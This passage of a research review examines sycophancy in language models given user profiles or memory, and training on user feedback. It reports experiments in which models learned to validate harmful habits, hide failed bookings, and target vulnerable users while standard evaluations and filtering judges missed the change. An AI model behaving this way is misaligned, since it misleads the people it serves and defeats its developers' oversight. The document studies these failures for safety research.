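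The students' gender and politics made no significant difference to agreement sycophancy. How accurately a model could describe their personality, which the researchers checked for two of the models, also made no significant difference. With only 38 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences.

A second test measured *perspective sycophancy*, which is when a model mirrors a user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on a topic such as immigration or taxes, once with a student's conversations in the context window and once without. The student then rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views, on a scale from 1 to 4, and how accurately the model had guessed those views.

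Adding the conversations did not significantly change the ratings on average, but it did when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly. Compared with students whose views the model could not guess, those whose views it described very accurately rated the explanations as closer to their own views, by about 0.4 points with Claude and 0.24 with GPT 4.1 Mini. Mirroring a viewpoint thus required correct information about the person, while agreement about personal conflicts rose without it. It is harder to say whether the mirroring was a fault, since a policy that suits a student's politics may be a good example. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgement.

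### Matched and mismatched profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gained more control by using invented people. They had 3,298 messages written, each meant to elicit agreement with one claim by a particular invented person, and labelled every claim in advance for how well evidence supports it. They then placed different texts before each message and had 14 models answer it. Their measure was again inappropriate agreement.

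There were 13 conditions, built from a one-paragraph profile and a conversation of 32,000 tokens. The main results, compared with the message alone, were:

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile, then that person's conversations | +3.53 |
| Profile, then conversations about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
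| Conversations about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Profile of a different person | little change |

Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages on average, so a matched profile raised the rate by roughly a third. Another person's profile barely changed it, which means the profile format alone does not explain the increase. Personal conversations, however, raised agreement even when they came from a different person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that personal, social content encourages agreement, and that matching that content to the user increases it further.

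Their long technical conversations slightly reduced agreement, whereas unrelated conversations increased it in three of the models that Jain and colleagues tested. Both teams tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. The filler text may also matter, since one team used maths and science problems and the other used general questions and writing tasks. The teams also counted different things as sycophantic, which may have affected the results.

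The profile lost influence as the distance between it and the message grew. Its own contribution fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when the technical conversation separated them, and to 1.82 when the person's own conversations did. The model may give less weight to text further back, or the conversations may already reveal what the profile contains. Assistants usually load notes at the start of a chat, so a profile may have its strongest effect on the first question, before the chat itself has begun to influence the answers.

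All 14 models became more sycophantic with a matched profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was about the same for high-stakes claims, where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as for medium-stakes claims (6.99 and 6.94 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. Invented people express their preferences more clearly and consistently than real ones, and notes about real users are patchier. The researchers designed every message to touch on the profile, whereas most real questions have nothing to do with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, also graded the answers, including its own.

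### Tests built to provoke failure

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions in which personalised models fail most often. They tested 13 models in four set-ups: with no information about the user, with a profile, with passages retrieved from past conversations, and with both. The profile had ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotional state and a stated preference. An automated judge compared each answer with a general one and scored how far it had moved towards the user's preferences, from 100 for no movement to 0 for the most.

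| Model | No information | Profile | Retrieved passages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8 | 40.1 | 87.4 | 39.5 |

With the profile alone, 11 of the 13 models lost more than half of their score. Retrieved passages usually had a smaller effect, perhaps because the researchers wrote the past conversations to be related to the question but not help answer it. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, since its score fell much further with both sources together than with either alone.

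These scores measure a change in the answer, which is not always a fault. An adviser who considers clients' preferences also gives different people different advice. The test with a clearer right answer used the same kind of Reddit conflicts as Jain and colleagues. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with a user who was plainly at fault in 67.5% of cases, and adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5 percentage points.

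Wang and colleagues measured two other problems. Models mentioned irrelevant personal details, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product correctly and then likened it to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer. Models also left out useful suggestions. On open questions, giving GPT-5.4 a profile reduced its coverage of the options that would have helped the user from 87.4% to 34.2%.

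The irrelevant remarks were much easier to remove than the sycophancy. The researchers told models to consider, before answering, whether the question called for the user's information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but its score for avoiding sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0. A profile can evidently change an answer's position without the answer mentioning the user. Users would find that bias hard to notice, because the answer would look like general advice.

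In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) built 1,700 items around 20 people from a collection of long dialogues to test for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy. They ran six models without memory and with four kinds of memory software. One kind only retrieved passages, while others also summarised the user or linked events together. Every combination of model and memory software scored lower overall than the same model without memory, by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

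In the sycophancy items, the user asserted a false fact connected with their interests, wanted support for one side of a moral dispute, or referred to something that never happened in their history. On a scale where 100 is complete resistance, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 for false facts without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0 with memory. For each model, the four memory systems gave fairly similar results on false facts. The more elaborate systems did worse overall mainly because they produced more irrelevant references.

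Models' weakness on the invented memories has little to do with stored data. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 on these items with no memory, so it often went along with a past it had no record of. With memory, its score fell further, to between 14.0 and 17.1.

Hu and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. When a model produces an answer, it gives each piece of earlier text some *attention*, which is roughly how much that piece contributes to the next word. Per word, stored memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory software also retrieved notes when none were relevant, because it returned the closest matches, however distant. The attention figures are consistent with memories crowding out the question, but they do not prove it, because a model can give a passage a lot of attention without that passage determining the answer.

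In *OP-Bench*, as in the messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, the user's own words often contain the doubtful claim. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the user's belief only in the memory and then asks a neutral question. Each of its 200 sycophancy items had 4 to 16 notes about the user. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2. Failures were much less common with memory turned off.

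The 97.8% failure rate could be far higher than the rate at which assistants with memory flatter their users in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues generated candidate items with a search that favoured those most likely to make models fail. They also had each model answer three times and counted the item as failed if any answer was bad. If every answer failed independently and at the same rate, a 97.8% failure rate per item would correspond to about 72% per answer. The test does show that a stored belief can bias the answer to a question that does not mention it.

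### How the harm is distributed

The worry was that per-user adaptation concentrates sycophancy on individuals. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the effect depends on who the user is. They took 1,000 questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers and repeated each one with 20 different sets of user information.

| Share of profiles that drew a sycophantic answer to the same question | Share of questions |
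|---|---|
| At least three-quarters | 57.8% |
| Between a quarter and about 70% | 36.7% |
| A quarter or fewer | 5.5% |

Nearly any profile was enough to cause trouble on more than half of the questions. Only 5.5% caused trouble just for a few particular kinds of user. But the group in between is too large to ignore. The sample also contained only questions that had already caused trouble, so it probably overrepresents those that cause trouble for everyone.

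When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. This fits with the previous result if the habit of siding with the user belongs to the shared model and the profile determines which side that is. If one user's profile records that she would rather buy a home and another's that he would rather rent, the same habit would give them opposite advice when they ask which makes more financial sense. Each answer would contain a different error, but a developer would trace both to the same fault in the shared model's weights.

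Mismatched profiles barely changed the answers in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, though they should have if nearly any profile can set off sycophancy. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for one person, so a stranger's profile often had no bearing on the claim. The profiles in the other study included emotional states and stated preferences, which gave the model something to agree with. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two designs directly.

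Models are more sycophantic toward some users than others even without stored information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages that varied in how open the user seemed to disagreement. The least open users treated the matter as settled, sounded defensive or plainly wanted support, while the most open invited criticism. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from the least open users, 16.6% from those in between and 14.0% from the most open. The 20-point gap between the least and most open users is almost three times the average effect of a matched profile.

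Adding a long personal conversation did not widen this gap. The rates became 34.3%, 18.8% and 16.8%. The model treated the least open users almost the same as before, but gave slightly less criticism to those who had invited it. In this test, personal context increased sycophancy towards the people who least wanted it. The pattern might be different for a memory that recorded a user's liking for encouragement and carried it into every later chat, but the test used fixed conversations, so it could not show that.

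These results support only part of the claim that per-user adaptation concentrates sycophancy. The errors differ between users, because a model can repeat a user's belief only if it has some evidence of that belief. How often a model makes them depends heavily on the shared model. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% in one model to 47.88% in another. A user of the second would probably gain much more by switching assistants than by deleting the assistant's memory of them. A company that turns memory on for everyone also exposes everyone to any tendency its shared model has to agree more when given a profile, though people with few stored opinions should notice it less.

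Averages across all users moved in a consistent direction in these experiments, so a developer can find the problem by running its sycophancy tests with realistic profiles loaded. Tests on an empty context window would miss most of it. A model can have a profile and hardly change, as with GPT 5.1 in the advice test and Claude 4.6 Opus in the test with invented people. Developers may also be able to withhold the profile when a question calls for correction, but that loses some of the benefits of memory.

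### Long use and personal weights

All of these experiments gave a model a fixed context and graded its reply, most of them after a single message, so they could not show whether a user's approval of flattery leads to more of it over time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exchanges could compound the effects they measured. Jain and colleagues expect more mirroring over periods longer than two weeks but did not test this. They cite an extreme case, reported by *The New York Times*, of a man who became convinced over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. An average over thousands of single answers would not show how often a long history leads to a case like this.

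*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest longer experiment, a Google DeepMind trial with 992 people. Each participant asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of each participant's earlier sessions in one group, a profile based on a survey in another, and no personal information in the third.

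In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the days and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation did not significantly change how close they felt. In a final task that tested over-reliance, people in the personalised groups accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the others did. The group whose chatbot remembered their sessions accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

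After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised chatbots, by about a third of a standard deviation. The version with memory had no stored information about them yet, but it did have an instruction to personalise, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest might explain the difference. This is further evidence that the instruction can affect the conversation independently of the information.

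The trial is some evidence against the idea that any memory quickly makes people dependent on an assistant. But it did not measure sycophancy, and five days is a short time to build up a history. After a pilot in which the model sometimes heightened the emotions in a conversation, the researchers told every version not to do so. This may have removed one way a personalised chatbot could go wrong.

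There is even less evidence about personal weights. The closest test is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the pooled ratings from the whole original group. They trained another on the same ratings, updating the shared weights while also learning a prefix of ten vectors for each user. Participants then talked to both versions, the original model, and a model given a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

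An automated grader scored the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 10. The two versions trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the other two. When the researchers held length and other traits constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Participants rated the model that used the written description 3.61 points below the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

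The published comparison combines the pooled and personal versions, so it does not show whether the personal prefixes made answers more sycophantic than the pooled ratings alone did. Participants rated the personal version only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. This may be because the prefixes changed little, and if so, they also had little opportunity to add flattery.

A full personal adapter could behave differently. In Kirk and colleagues' design, each user's prefix was a mixture of components learned from the whole group, each person contributed only about 45 ratings on average, and the prefixes stayed fixed while people used the model. An adapter that a developer kept retraining on one person's approval would have far more freedom to learn that person's taste for praise, but none of these studies included one.

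## How a shared update can learn to treat some users differently

A shared model uses the same weights for everyone, but each answer depends on that person's prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, training on pooled feedback can teach the model to flatter one kind of user and correct another. The harm then falls on a minority, even if the developer stores nothing for any individual.

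Suppose 2% of users give a score of 1 to an answer that endorses their bad plan and 0 to honest advice, while the other 98% do the opposite:

| Model's behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Endorses everyone's bad plan | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.98 |
| Endorses the plans of the 2% and is honest with the rest | 1.00 |

Only a model that tells the two groups apart can get the highest reward. In practice, a prompt usually contains clues and no certain label. Let p be the share of users with a given clue who reward endorsement, a the extra reward they give for it, and b the reward that the other users take away. Endorsing the plans of everyone with that clue pays when

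**p · a > (1 − p) · b**

If a and b are equal, training favours endorsement only when p exceeds one half. Suppose a certain phrase appears in the messages of 90% of the users who want endorsement and 1% of the others. About 65% of the people who use the phrase then want endorsement, so training favours endorsing the plans of everyone who uses it, including the 35% who want honesty. If 10% of the others used the phrase, p would fall to about 16% and training would favour honesty.

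The result also depends on how strongly the majority objects. If b is only a hundredth of a, endorsing everyone's plan raises the average reward even if the model can't tell which users are in the 2%, because they react so much more strongly than the rest. A shared update can therefore harm a few people or lower standards for everyone, depending on what the model can detect and how strongly each group reacts.

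Human preferences vary with clues like these. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people favoured validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A reward model trained on such data could learn to reward agreement more when a user's message is defensive than when it is open.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such a strategy. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that is small by the standards of 2026, and repeated the following cycle until the reward stopped rising:

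1. The current version of the model answers 160 opening prompts for each variant of a task.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The software treats the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
4. KTO, the method that learns from votes on single answers, updates the weights, and the new version starts the next round.

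The researchers chose four kinds of task in which a user might reward a bad answer. At first, they made every simulated user do so.

| Task | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat with someone tempted by a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a flight, hotel, meal or event with a tool that always fails | No mention of the failure | To pretend the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
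| Advice on whether to try something risky | A pleasant short-term experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

Harmful answers became common within a few rounds, although the original model's safety training had made them rare in most of the tasks. The same happened with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

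### Finding two users in a hundred

Users in a therapy-style chat are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. Each message came with notes like those an assistant's memory might hold, including the user's age, job, history and character traits. In one group, the traits suggested that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful validation. In the other group, the traits suggested independence, and the users rewarded good advice.

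When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while it behaved appropriately with the rest. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade at smaller shares. They also gave a model trained with 10% vulnerable users two versions of one man's request for help, which differed only in his listed traits. The model urged him to relapse in one and helped him look for alternatives in the other. When they asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

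The notes practically labelled the vulnerable users, which may have made the task too easy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with other clues and an even split between the two groups. In one version, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the vulnerable users faster than when the notes called them gullible. Describing someone as gullible also seems to make a safety-trained model more careful, which delays its discovery that bad advice earns a good rating.

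In another version, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish them only by talking to them. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users. Because the clues were imperfect, it also did so in 20% of conversations with the others, who would have rewarded good advice. Deleting sensitive traits from an assistant's memory would not reliably prevent targeting if a hobby or a few exchanges can reveal the same thing.

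### Why the usual checks missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models. Scores often did not change even when every simulated user had rewarded bad answers, and with 2% vulnerable users they did not differ from the original model's. A general test contains few of the clues that trigger the behaviour, so it mostly measures how the model treats the other 98%. This resembles the corrupted model that became less helpful only on prompts with certain dates, except that here ordinary ratings created the trigger unintentionally.

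The researchers then tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style chats, even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that it had worked.

The other remedy used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it considered harmful before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale, as well as using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to question whether the user really wanted to travel. GPT-4o-mini often let this through, although the researchers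 had told it that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

In the therapy-style chats and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It learned from the borderline conversations that passed, and its behaviour became more extreme than any of them. A stronger judge might catch more, but some answers will always fall just below any threshold for harm, and the worst of those tend to get the highest ratings.

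### Would personal adapters be worse?

Williams and colleagues expected these effects to be worse if each user had a separately trained adapter, because it would tailor answers more finely than a shared model can. They wrote this in a footnote and did not test it.

There are reasons to doubt this expectation for a new user. If 2% of users are vulnerable and rate as often as everyone else, they contribute about 20,000 of every million ratings. A shared model can learn a manipulative tactic from all of these ratings and use it in its first conversation with a new person who seems similar. One person's adapter starts from the safety-trained model and learns only from that person's few ratings, so a harmful answer has to occur by chance before a thumbs-up can reinforce it. Over a longer period the expectation is more plausible, because no other user's ratings would correct the adapter.

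### How far the simulation can be trusted

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in real products. The simulated users rated every conversation, and training used only the best- and worst-rated ones, which gives a much clearer signal than real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-ups were artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. Conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

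There is some evidence that real users reward harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude, found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions, compared with 2% in the experiment. It also found that users gave more thumbs-up than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, or lead them to judgements and actions that were not really their own. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to these conversations too. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

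Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users can mislead a reward model in other ways. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these ratings for Meta's chat characters. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between types of conversation that the models could learn to recognise the type and ignore the quality of the answer. Meta now uses the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. The finding is evidence that a reward model can learn to treat some situations differently for no good reason, but it does not show that the chatbot targeted anyone.

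Another piece of supporting evidence has weakened since 2024. Williams and colleagues had cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues, an experiment with real people in which training appeared to make answers more convincing but not more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, one of whom had led the targeting study, later re-examined it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never received the story. When they fixed these faults in one experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they still think that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

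### Larger models are safer in some tasks and worse in others

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four tasks with 11 open models that had 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model was towards these users than towards the others, and calculated the correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap always grew with size, and −1 that it always shrank.

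| Task | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something risky | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the advice task step by step until it resembled the therapy task. The therapy instructions told the model that it was a therapist and that the user was vulnerable. In the advice task, the model was a general chatbot and had to infer from the tone of a message that the user wanted validation. Larger models seem better at following an explicit warning, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a hint. This fits the earlier finding that the model was quicker to exploit users who liked red than users described as gullible.

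Two models with 7 billion weights and no safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy task as the smallest chat models, so the protection in that task came from safety training, not size alone. The training method may also matter. This study's method compares five answers to the same prompt, so it can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces fairly often, whereas the 2024 study selected the ten highest-rated conversations out of 160, so a single rare harmful answer could enter the training data.

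Testing a model before training did not show how it would respond to training. The three largest models in one family began with no gap, but one of them ended up with a larger gap than the two smallest. Like the 2024 study, this one used simulated users and small models. Half of its users were exploitable, so it does not show whether the result at 2% would hold.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

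When paid annotators provide the feedback, a model usually receives no information about the person who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on average. The same can be true of training on users' reactions if users don't say what they want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations directly in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be an empathetic listener, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0 to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum on personal conflicts, half by people whom the forum had judged to be at fault. An answer counted as an endorsement if it told the writer they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

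The original model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault, and training without validation seekers left this almost unchanged. Endorsement rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of seekers. Asking for honesty hardly helped: on average across the runs with about 25% or 50% seekers, endorsement of writers at fault rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points when they didn't.

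The model also endorsed more of the writers who were not at fault, up from 61% to between 67% and 78% in the runs with about 25% seekers. The researchers analysed this with *signal-detection theory*, which separates how well a judge can tell two cases apart from how readily the judge says yes. They found that the model was no worse at recognising fault but needed less reason to endorse someone. It rarely challenged users during training, so those who wanted reflection had few chances to reward it for doing so. In the formula above, b was small.

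When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result was much closer to that of the 2024 experiment. The model endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than the original model with other users who were at fault.

A rough count shows how differently the harm falls. Take 100 writers at fault, 25 of whom want validation, and assume that the original model endorses 34% of each group:

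| Goal during training | Seekers endorsed (of 25) | Others endorsed (of 75) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | about 10 | about 31 | about 42 |
| Stated | at least 24 | 2 to 22, depending on the run | about 26 to 46 |

The hidden case applies the measured trend equally to both groups. Stating the goal might reduce the total number of bad answers, but nearly every seeker would get a bad answer. The average over all users could therefore improve while the people most likely to act on bad advice became worse off.

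Standard tests did not detect the change here either. Scores on a common sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original Qwen model's, while endorsement of writers at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The researchers recommend tests that use cases where the user is known to be at fault and that include requests for honesty. Their attempts to penalise endorsement worked in only some runs, though they did not try the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

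Five of six publicly released empathetic models were also more likely than the models they were built from to endorse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those models differ from their originals in several ways, so the comparison does not prove that the mix of users caused this. The controlled experiment relied on one family of simulated users. In one run, giving each type of user an arbitrary tag did not lead to targeting, whereas favourite colour did in the 2024 study.

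### Training that uses the user's history on purpose

The model with stated goals had information about the user, and its reward depended on that information. Jin and colleagues at Meta built a system with the same two features for a useful purpose, and call it *reinforcement learning from human interaction*. A developer might want such a system because training on the average preference would override minority preferences. Of 5,000 ChatGPT users whose conversations they summarised, 84.5% preferred a serious and formal tone and 4.9% a casual one.

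The system uses each user's persona, the written summary of their past conversations, to create pairs of better and worse answers in one of two ways:

- **From follow-ups.** When a user objects or asks for a change, the model rewrites its answer accordingly, and the rewrite becomes the better answer. The software discards the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and also removes examples of poor general quality.
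- **From a reward model.** The model writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model that receives the persona scores them all, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

Training uses a version of DPO in which the persona p appears beside the prompt x. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it tries to raise

**log σ( k · [ log π(y⁺ | x, p)/π₀(y⁺ | x, p) − log π(y⁻ | x, p)/π₀(y⁻ | x, p) ] )**

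Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, k is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training with this formula increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, given this prompt and persona.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and had another model, o3, compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained model's answers.

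| Training | Persona given when answering | Better fit to the user | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| None | Yes | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | No | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Rewards based on personas | No | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| Rewards based on personas | Yes | 62.3% | 52.5% |
| Rewrites from follow-ups | No | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Rewrites from follow-ups | Yes | 62.5% | 54.9% |

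The model in the last row gained the most over the untrained model, 24.3 points for fit and 22.4 overall. Much of this gain came from training in general, because rewards that ignored the user already added about 15 points on both measures. Basing the rewards on personas added another 8.3 points for fit and 3.4 overall. Ten human participants preferred the two new versions to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they did not compare them with the version whose rewards ignored the user.

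Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten people. The filter mattered even more. Learning from follow-ups improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 points without it. In a separate experiment without personas, simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong, and training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

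None of these tests measured sycophancy. The judge first summarised the user's past conversations into a persona and then assessed which answer suited it, so a recorded wish for reassurance would count in favour of a reassuring answer. The filter may remove some of these cases, but it scores rewrites against the same persona. The problem is easier to detect than in training directly on thumbs ratings, because the persona is plain text and a developer can check it for wishes that should not affect the reward.

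*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a later method that needs no separate reward model. The model recalculates the probabilities of its earlier answer after seeing the user's follow-up, and training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones, much as Cursor does with written hints. The researchers used this method to improve a model with conversations from many users, and report that it can also keep adapting a model to one person without explicit feedback. Users may follow up to correct a mistake or to demand agreement, so this method also needs a way to tell the two apart.

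Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of past conversations, but they expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its users after release. Such a model's answers would influence the conversations used to create the next persona and to train the model further.

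## Echo chambers around one user and around all users

Once a model's answers influence what its users think and write, their later feedback partly repeats what the model told them. An echo chamber can then form around one person or around everyone who shares the model.

The personal loop depends on what the assistant stores about a user. Suppose Ana tells her assistant that her manager wants to push her out.

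1. The assistant adds this belief to its notes about her.
2. When she later asks about a curt email from the manager, the software puts the note in the context window, and the answer leans towards her reading of the email.
3. Ana takes the answer as a second opinion and grows surer that she is right.
4. She describes the manager more harshly the next time, and the assistant rewrites the note to match.

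The collective loop runs through the shared weights.

1. The developer trains the model on many people's ratings and texts, so it learns views that most of them accept, much as a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers.
2. The model gives similar answers to everyone who asks.
3. Some users adopt these views, and others paste the model's wording into their own essays and posts.
4. The developer collects new ratings and texts and trains the next version on them.

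In both loops, somebody counts the same evidence twice. Ana treats the assistant's answer as independent of what she told it, and the developer treats new ratings as independent of the model that helped form them. The personal loop would make people's views diverge, because it returns each person's own view to them, while the collective loop would make their views more alike. Gârbacea warns that if everyone consults a differently personalised system, a society may lose the common information that public debate depends on.

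### When the echo outgrows the evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this double counting mathematically. Users try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user takes a noisy measurement, and an AI adviser combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result to them all. The users add the report to their own evidence, unaware that it already contains that evidence.

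Let n be the number of users, m the weight that the AI gives each user's belief, and h the weight that each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. The users' beliefs never settle on the truth if

**n · m · h > 1**

If the product is 1 or less, they do. Qiu and colleagues call the permanent entrenchment of a belief *lock-in*. In simulations with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time.

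The condition follows from how confidence passes between the users and the AI. Suppose each user starts with confidence c, measured as an amount of evidence. The AI adds up everyone's confidence, discounted by m, and reports n · m · c. Each user discounts that report by h, and so gets back n · m · h · c. With 100 users and m and h both 0.2, each round trip multiplies the old confidence by 4, or about a thousandfold after five trips. A new measurement still counts only once, so chance errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything that people learn later. If the product n · m · h were 0.5, the echo would halve on each trip and new evidence would outweigh it.

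Large groups need very little trust to reach the threshold:

| Users sharing the AI | Trust needed for lock-in, if m and h are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 |
| 4 | more than 0.5 |
| 100 | more than 0.1 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.01 |

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would not solve the problem, because it "merely shrinks" one chamber for all users into a small chamber for each. Their formula partly supports this, since lock-in can happen with a single user, but it takes far more trust than lock-in across all users. If Ana gives the assistant's view half the weight of her own, lock-in requires the assistant to give her view more than twice the weight it gives its other evidence. An assistant that drops a well-supported answer whenever she objects might do that, and giving models a user's profile makes most of them more agreeable.

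The advantage of small chambers shrinks if the AI gives each person less weight as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people do this too, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives all n users a fixed total weight M, each gets M / n, and the condition becomes M · h > 1 for any number of users. Ordinary RLHF is closer to this case, because the developer sets the strength of optimisation separately from the number of ratings. With a fixed total weight, the claim that personalisation only changes the size of the chamber is about right.

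The number of users still affects how wrong the locked-in belief is. If 100 users make independent errors, these partly cancel out, and the typical error in their average is about a tenth of one person's. But people with personalized models can discover an error by comparing answers with a friend whose assistant said something different. Users of a shared model who compare answers will find that they agree, which may make them even more confident.

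The model leaves out such conversations between users, as well as fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues describe their effect as an open problem.

### Simulated believers and real conversations

The researchers then replaced the numbers with written opinions. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with views on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline will be good for later generations. The same model played an authority that combined all their views and announced the result. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their views after consulting it.

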